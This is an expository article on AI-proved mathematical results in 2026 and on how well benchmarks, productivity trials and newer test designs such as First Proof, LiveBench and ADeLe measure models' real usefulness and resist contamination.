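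OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles in which each variable takes one of *k* values and each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the other's. In some puzzles a solver can satisfy nearly all the constraints at once, and in others hardly any. The conjecture states that telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard when *k* is large enough, which means that no fast method exists unless a very wide class of hard problems also has one. This implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard.

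The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards a proof of the conjecture, which many of her colleagues had doubted was true. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her first reactions. She found the paper almost unreadable, with irrelevant citations, but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a new way of encoding possible solutions so that spot checks reveal errors. She still thought there might be another proof that used a more natural code.

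Another result contradicted what many experts believed. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ steps, and the exponent of the fastest possible method is called ω. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω is 2. OpenAI's model found a method with exponent 9/4 in October, and in November it proved that no method has a smaller exponent. When GPT-4 was unsure of a coded message, it tended to guess whatever was most common in ordinary text. A model that similarly favored the most common answer here would have tried to prove that ω is 2.

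### How much people contributed

Alpöge contributed a good deal to the Riemann proof. In an account quoted by Mowshowitz, he says he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right version of the problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me". One of Claude's contributions was to repeat a construction about √*X* times when studying the numbers up to *X*, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The proof therefore shows what Claude could do with an expert who had prepared for this problem since his student days, but not that Claude would have found the proof alone.

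People gave much less help with an earlier result. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic employees asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and, after a first run failed, told it to "believe in yourself", according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved a known bound on a related question. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that this problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. The employees' instructions contained no mathematical ideas, so this one can hardly have come from them.

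OpenAI's October release is the best evidence about work without guidance. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is roughly one group for every 11 problems, so the model failed on most of what it tried, though mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems.

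Outsiders can't always tell whose ideas a proof contains. In September OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a rival proof with Alpöge, suggested that the origins of OpenAI's proof might be less clear than they seemed, according to Scientific American. People were also making progress on the Unique Games Conjecture, where three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of an AI proof (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). But on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another central conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, with different numerical bounds (Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). These two proofs make it unlikely that such results depend on one gifted collaborator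 or one company's model.

### From proofs to other work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He also answers the objection that AI companies report only the famous problems that suit their models. He says people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one whose solution would be a warning sign. This is a good reply to the charge of selective reporting, but it doesn't show that the result extends to work that nobody can definitely test.

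Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that models could prove the hardest theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. Chollet and colleagues' account from January 2026 allows for this too. They named two conditions, plenty of written knowledge and feedback from a machine, and mathematics meets both.

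The feedback makes a large difference. If each of the 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake, an unchecked proof would contain 17 mistakes on average, and one might be enough to ruin it. Lean flags each mistake at once, so the model can try again. In wedding planning, a mistake such as booking the wrong date may not be discovered until the day of the wedding.

Benchmark scores did not help forecasters anticipate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Models saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier in September, but in mid-November the forecast on the site Metaculus was still about 2035. Mowshowitz warns that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date. Even so, people who knew about the high mathematics scores underestimated the models. If scores simply exaggerated ability, we would expect those people to have overestimated them.

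### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Programming is a useful case because automatic tests and human reviewers can judge the same work. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a small comparison of the two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects, and its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them. METR's staff reviewed the passing code and found that none of it was ready to add to the project. It typically lacked documentation or tests of its own, or didn't meet the project's style standards. METR estimated that a programmer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix each passing attempt.

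In March 2026 METR published a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI had just abandoned over leaked answers and faulty tests. The study used 296 fixes written by AI models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed the fixes without being told whether AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests.

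The maintainers also approved only 68% of the original human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them. METR adjusted for this when it calculated its figure of one half. But the models had only one try, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments from a reviewer and revises the code. The study therefore shows that the benchmark overstates how much finished work a model produces unaided, but it didn't measure how many of the models' fixes the maintainers would have accepted after a round of comments.

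Cognition, a company that makes AI programming tools, built this standard into FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from October 2026 that grades a change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. The best score in Anthropic's comparison of November 2026 was 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2. A year earlier, the best models had scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks differ, so the 32-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the stricter standard alone. Still, it shows that a buyer who took the older figure as the share of programming jobs a model can finish would be badly misled.

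### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists success rates for tasks of two lengths, measured by how long a person would need to do them. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without human help.

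If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of failure, a task twice as long would have the square of the shorter task's success rate. The third column shows the success rates under that assumption.

| | Tasks of 2–4 hours | Expected for 4–8 hours | Actual for 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| October 2026 | 46% | 21% | 35% |

The agents did much better on the longer tasks than this simple model predicts. Their failures therefore probably come less from slips that build up over time than from particular tasks that they can't do at any length. (Researchers may also give agents only those long tasks that look suitable, which would have the same effect on the figures.)

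The success rates by type of task support the same conclusion. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, and on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the second kind core software engineering. The lower rate is for programming, even though models have some of their highest benchmark scores there. The code in these tasks has to run fast on particular hardware and fit into a large private system, and public benchmarks rarely test either.

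These are the developer's estimates of its own product, but the tasks are real work that nobody designed as a test. In September, in an earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI stated that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the agents succeed on only 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, so they can't be relied on to do most tasks of that length. People at the company still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

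### Office tasks and freelance projects

Two tests of professional work gave very different results for the same generation of models. OpenAI released one of them, GDPval, in September 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks, which come from 44 occupations and include preparing a legal brief or a nursing plan. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-5's work at least as good as the expert's in 39% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.1's in 48%.

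A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and computer games. Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

Task length alone probably doesn't explain why GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. A GDPval task takes a person about seven hours on average, and a Remote Labor Index project about 29. With a 39% chance at each task, GPT-5 would complete four GDPval tasks in a row 2% of the time, which is close to 1.7%. But OpenAI's research tasks show that success doesn't fall with length in this way, so the match is probably a coincidence. The kind of work also differed. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and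 reference files, and mostly end in a document, a spreadsheet or slides. Many of the freelance projects required video, sound or three-dimensional models, which language models handled poorly, and evaluators complained of poor quality, missing parts and files that would not open.

GPT-5.4 reached 83% on GDPval by March 2026, so the test went from difficult to nearly saturated in about six months. The best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen only to 3.75% around the end of 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are too old to describe Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but they do show that two serious attempts to measure professional work can differ by a factor of more than 20 for one model. The rise on GDPval may also partly reflect preparation, since OpenAI has acknowledged training its models specifically for professional work.

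### Whether AI makes people faster

A researcher can measure how much time a model saves instead of judging its work. In early 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI, which usually meant Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

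The last finding means that surveys of how much time people think they save are poor evidence. The slowdown was found among experts working on code they knew very well. In a trial with nearly 5,000 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, those with access to the much weaker GitHub Copilot of 2022 and 2023 completed 26% more tasks. The trial with the better model had the worse outcome, presumably because the programmers and projects were so different. Comparing separate trials therefore can't show whether higher scores lead to more useful models.

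METR repeated its experiment with AI tools from late 2025. Programmers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because some programmers had refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and others had held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it.

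### Do better models do more useful work?

To find out whether scores predict usefulness, a researcher has to give comparable people different models for the same work. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, did this in 2024 with 300 professional translators and 13 language models of different sizes. For every tenfold increase in the computing used to train the model, the translators finished 12% faster, and graders rated their work higher. In a later experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked with models of different ages. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, with smaller gains on tasks that required the model to use tools over several steps.

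Merali related usefulness to training compute and release date, not directly to benchmark scores. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training compute almost completely determines exam scores once every model has had equal practice. Together the results suggest that more training compute both raises scores and makes models more useful, which supports the view that scores track a general capability, at least for work in which a person supervises the model. The gains in usefulness were modest, though, at 8% a year. Over the same years, models went from failing many benchmarks to saturating them, which is a much larger change.

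Unreliability may explain part of this mismatch. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes, and instructing a model and checking its work takes 20. If the model fails, the person still has to do the whole job. With a success rate of 25%, the average time is 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 65 minutes, so using the model wastes time. At 46% the average is 52 minutes, and at 79% it is 33. A model can therefore improve a lot on a benchmark before it saves any time, and then quickly become valuable.

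Slow adoption may limit firms' profits from AI, but it can't explain why a maintainer rejects finished code or why a client would refuse an animation. Poor measurement makes a model look better when benchmarks ignore documentation and style, and less useful when trials lose the keenest users. This problem is growing as models improve. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

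The remaining explanations are missing context and narrow training. A new employee with excellent grades would also write code that a maintainer rejects, because nobody has explained the project's unwritten rules. Narrow training of the kind Sutskever described would also lead to low success on private, unfamiliar software. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving a model and a newly hired programmer the same project documents and past review comments, then letting both revise their work after feedback. If the model caught up with the programmer, it had mostly lacked information. If it kept making mistakes that the programmer had stopped making, narrow training would be the more likely cause.

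## Test designs meant to separate general ability from preparation

Test designers can largely prevent leaks by keeping questions secret or replacing them often, but they have no equally reliable way to stop developers from training models on similar tasks. Some newer designs try to make this training less useful. Another, ADeLe, estimates a model's abilities and uses those estimates to predict its results on tests it hasn't taken.

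### Private questions and who may see them

A private test set prevents leaks only if developers can't see the questions either. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose this. OpenAI gave permission in time for its December announcement of o3, which it said had solved just over a quarter of the problems. The next-best model had solved about 2%.

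According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch AI acknowledged that its contract hadn't prevented it from telling them.

Critics worried that OpenAI had trained o3 on FrontierMath problems. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI cited a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the problems in training, and argued that developers benefit from a test their models haven't trained on. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept the agreement. As Epoch AI described it, the agreement also didn't stop OpenAI from reading the problems and choosing similar practice material. The 50 withheld problems couldn't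 be used to check o3 because Epoch AI was still finishing the set.

Epoch AI has since compared how OpenAI's models do on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on problems whose solutions it doesn't. The figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and its reports on GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

| | OpenAI has the solutions | OpenAI doesn't have the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
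| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the withheld problems, the opposite of what we would expect if they had memorised solutions. But all three took the same 48 problems, and the withheld ones may be easier. In that case, OpenAI's access could have helped its models without showing up in the table. Checking whether rival developers' models show the same gap would be a better test. On the easier Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points worse on the withheld problems, but only 53 problems were withheld. The margin of error is about 15 points, so the true difference could be zero or as much as 25 points.

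Access to solutions can't explain the 98% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4. Even if all seven problems that Epoch AI removed in June 2026 were among the 20 withheld ones, 13 withheld problems would remain. Astra missed only one problem on the whole tier, so it must have solved at least 12 of those 13. This argument assumes that OpenAI hadn't gained access to more of the withheld problems by then.

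Secrecy also has drawbacks. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that people who can't see the problems don't know what a higher score means. A rise from 30% to 60% could come from much better reasoning, or from problems that were easier than their writers thought. Errors can also last longer when few people see the questions. The June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI.

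Keeping problems secret also doesn't prevent shortcuts. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently because it found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip most of the intended steps. Finding such a paper is a useful research skill, but not the one the problem was meant to test.

### Questions with a date

Testers can also use questions written after a model's training data ended. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected problems from three programming-contest websites and recorded the date of each contest. DeepSeek's model did much worse on problems from after August 2023, and GPT-4o on those from after October 2023. Each drop came at about the time the model was released or its training data ended. If the contests had become harder, both models' scores should have fallen in the same month.

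A benchmark that relies on dated questions needs a steady supply of new ones. LiveCodeBench's sixth release has 1,055 problems, the latest from April 2025. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, it was still the newest official release in July 2026. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, uses it. A model with training data from after April 2025 could have seen every problem.

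In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) planned for this upkeep. They take material from recent mathematics competitions, news articles, film plots and scientific abstracts. One task is to correct spelling mistakes that a program has inserted into a new abstract. Each month they replace about a sixth of the questions, and they wait a month before publishing the new ones. *Position* (2026) describes the same schedule and analyses LiveBench results for 58 models.

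At any time, about five-sixths of LiveBench's questions are public, so a developer who updates a model often could still train on some of them. White and colleagues also tend to replace the easiest tasks, which makes the test harder over time, so a score from January isn't comparable with one from June. To address this, they keep 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard and test them all on the new questions. If every model's score falls, the questions have probably become harder.

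Writing new questions of the same type doesn't prevent developers from training models on that type of task. For example, a developer can prepare a model for LiveBench's spelling-correction task by inserting mistakes into a million abstracts and training the model to correct them, without seeing a LiveBench question.

### New research problems

First Proof, a nonprofit project run by mathematicians, replaces all its problems for each batch of tests. In the third batch, in October 2026, five AI systems had 24 hours to solve ten research problems without human help. Each problem already had a solution of at most 12 pages, which the project published only after the test. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the answers without knowing which system had written them. Wrong answers could lose marks, so leaving a problem blank could score better than guessing.

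First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems by itself. ProofCouncil, a harness that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine. A system based on the open model Kimi K3 solved none. Experts read the whole argument, so a model can't get full credit for a lucky final answer, as it can on FrontierMath. They also found faults an automatic grader would miss. Only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately.

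Astra and ProofCouncil had each solved two fewer problems in the previous batch. The systems may have improved, or the new batch may have been easier. Running the older systems on the new problems would help show which. Ten problems also give a very rough estimate. Seven correct answers are consistent with a true success rate from about 40% to 89%, by the Wilson interval.

### Questions written by software

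A program can write new questions in seconds. LiveBench includes Zebra puzzles, in which a solver works out from clues who stands where in a line. One of them has three people, each with a food, a nationality and a hobby:

- The person who likes garlic is on the far left.
- The Thai person is somewhere to the right of the person who likes magic tricks.
- The Chinese person is between the person who likes cucumber and the person who likes puzzles.

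The Chinese person must be in the middle. Garlic is on the left, so cucumber is on the right, and the person who likes puzzles is on the left. The Thai person has to be to the right of somebody, so they are on the right and the magician is in the middle. The Thai person's hobby is filmmaking, the only one remaining.

Software can generate new Zebra puzzles by changing the people, the clues and the length of the line, so a model gains little from memorising any one puzzle. But a developer can use the same software to make practice puzzles, and a single method solves them all. With three people there are only 216 possible arrangements, few enough to check one by one. The software produces only the kinds of puzzle its programmer thought of. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has a method for Zebra puzzles, but much weaker evidence that it could invent a method for a new kind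 of problem.

### Making practice less useful

The ARC Prize Foundation concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that private tasks must differ in kind from public ones. Suppose the public tasks use 1,000 kinds of rule, and a developer generates 5,000 practice tasks with rules chosen at random. The chance that the practice includes any particular kind is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

The model will have practised nearly all the kinds of task in the private set if they are the same 1,000 kinds, but only about half the private tasks will be familiar if the other half use new kinds. The private ARC-AGI-3 games also differ in kind from the public ones, but they are harder too, so a lower score on them could be due to the unfamiliar kinds or the added difficulty. Testing the same people on both sets would show how much harder the private games are.

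ARC-AGI-3 also gives higher scores to models that learn in fewer actions. This penalises a model that succeeds by trying everything, but not one that has practised similar games beforehand.

Another approach is to give every model the same practice before the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did for MMLU and GSM8K. This works only if the shared practice is extensive enough to make earlier differences in preparation unimportant. A university might be able to give a small open model enough practice in school mathematics, but it could hardly match the programming practice that a leading developer buys. It would also need permission to retrain the model.

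### ADeLe

DeepSeek R1 scored a widely reported 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A user can't tell from this figure whether the model will solve a particular problem, easy or hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict success on individual questions. *Nature* published their method, ADeLe, in 2026.

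One test design begins with 18 scales for what a question demands, each from 0 to 5 and above, with sample questions for each level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need for it. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

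In one example question, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look for the marble, a test-taker must realise that she falsely believes it is still in the basket. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for working with quantities.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement).

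The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and profiled each one. To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher. They fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI's capabilities index uses, but replaced a benchmark's difficulty with the level a question demands.

A model's ability is the question level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, this was 4.3 in natural science. If the curve relating its success rate to question level had a slope of 1, the model would answer 79% of level 3 questions correctly and 33% of level 5 questions. It answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would lower that score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

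A profile can also explain why a model fails a question. If the question requires level 4 logical reasoning and the model has only level 2, it will probably fail, even if its subject knowledge is strong. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues used software fitted to each model's past results to estimate how success depended on all 19 ratings together.

They scored the predictions with a statistic called AUROC. If we pick at random one question the model got right and one it got wrong, AUROC is the probability that the software gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting from the model's average score alone, because that prediction is the same for every question.

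| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average error in the predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks the software had learned from | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

These averages give more weight to the stronger models. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the questions' text matched ADeLe on familiar tasks, but did slightly worse on new tasks and much worse on new benchmarks. ADeLe's small errors in the last column mean that when it predicts a 70% chance of success, the model usually succeeds about 70% of the time. On new benchmarks, ADeLe still ranks about a quarter of question pairs in the wrong order.

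The ADeLe Team explains that factor analysis, which produces the general factor, can't detect an ability that all the models have or that all of them lack, because such an ability doesn't vary between models. ADeLe avoids this problem by profiling each model separately, so its results don't depend on which other models are tested. Kearns also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis, but needed results from thousands of models.

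An ADeLe profile does not show where an ability came from. If a developer trains a model on logic puzzles, its estimated logical reasoning will rise, whether or not the skill extends to other problems. But ADeLe could help detect narrow preparation, because a narrowly trained model should score lower than its profile predicts on new benchmarks that make the same demands. In the study, predictions for reasoning models got worse on new benchmarks by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for other models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in their question set, which included few questions hard enough for the best models. To test for narrow preparation, they would need to check whether the models scored lower than predicted, not just whether the predictions were less accurate.

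ADeLe's protection against leaks is weak because GPT-4o rates how unusual each question is without searching any model's training data. The published results are also old, since the strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1. The best models solved many questions even at level 5, so the present set is probably too easy to measure GPT-6 Astra. It contains only text and has no long tasks for agents. The ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help build newer versions.

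The ADeLe Team used the same ratings to check whether 14 benchmarks measure the abilities their makers claim. For nine of them, including tests based on the SAT and on the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam, the claimed and measured abilities did not overlap. This standard is strict, because a benchmark counts as a good measure of an ability only if its questions require that ability at a wide range of levels. A test can therefore require careful reading throughout and still fail as a measure of reading.

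### What testers should report

Adamczewski and Bloom list common faults in announcements about AI and mathematics, several of them taken from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Developers announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost, the number of attempts and how much people helped. If a developer announces ten solved problems, readers need to know whether the model tried 20 or 2,000. FrontierMath Erdős avoids these faults by giving every model the same problems, budget and published harness. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that contamination is still possible, since part of a solution may already be in the literature.

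A report should also identify the exact version of the model. OpenAI's figure for o3 on FrontierMath probably came from a version with more computing power than the one it released, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. A report should state costs too. In the third First Proof batch, Astra cost $36 and ProofCouncil $1,888, about 52 times as much for two more problems. Both used the same model, but a reader who saw only the scores might think ProofCouncil's was much better.

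Training exposure is the hardest thing to report, because only the developer has the records. A useful statement would cover whether the training data included the benchmark's public tasks, how many similar tasks the developer bought or generated, and which employees could see private questions. Outsiders would still have to trust the statement unless an auditor could inspect the records.

The table compares how well each design deals with the main problems.

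| Design | Leaked questions | Shortcuts | Targeted training | Relevance to outside work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Strong, if developers can't see them | Weak | Weak | Depends on the questions |
| Dated questions | Strong until the questions age | Weak | Weak if the task types stay the same | Depends on the questions |
| New research problems with expert grading | Strong | Strong | Moderate | High for mathematics |
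| Questions written by software | Strong against copied questions | Moderate | Weak, since developers can do the same | Usually low |
| Private tasks of a different kind | Strong, if developers can't see them | Moderate | Moderate | Low for puzzles and games |
| Scores for efficient learning | None by themselves | Moderate against trial and error | Weak against earlier practice | Depends on the task |
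| Equal practice for every model | None by itself | Weak | Strong, where testers can retrain the models | Depends on the test |
| ADeLe | Weak | Moderate | Moderate, if testers add new benchmarks | Good, if someone rates real work tasks |
| Full reporting | Moderate, if an auditor can check | Weak | Moderate, if an auditor can check | None by itself |

### Whether new tasks can keep up

Any test that influences customers or investors gives developers a reason to prepare for it. A better design may only change how they prepare. If testers hide the questions, developers can generate similar ones. They can also train models on thousands of short games to prepare for a test that rewards efficient learning.

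The usual reply is that preparing for particular kinds of task stops being worthwhile if testers keep introducing new ones. Suppose testers choose ten of 500 kinds of task for each test. A developer who prepares for 100 kinds will, on average, have prepared for only two of the ten. If the next test uses ten others, the developer has to start again or prepare for far more kinds. Beyond some point, it should take less work to improve the model's ability to handle unfamiliar tasks.

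This approach works only if the tasks differ substantially. If the 500 kinds are variations on 20 themes, preparing for those 20 may be enough. It also requires steady work from people. The ARC Prize Foundation set up a game studio to produce its games, and First Proof needs thirty experts for each round of grading. A new format also makes progress harder to measure, since a lower score may mean only that the tasks are harder. Testers could reduce this problem by rating the demands of each new set with a method like ADeLe and by running the same few older models on every set.

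Developers could also respond by preparing for as many kinds of task as possible, as Patel suggested. If the resulting skills carried over to other kinds of task, models would do well on the new tests, and the preparation would have produced some general ability. If not, scores should drop each time the tasks change. First Proof's next batch, planned for January 2027, will again consist of research problems in mathematics. It will test whether models can solve new problems in a field that developers have prepared for heavily, but not whether they can handle an unfamiliar field.
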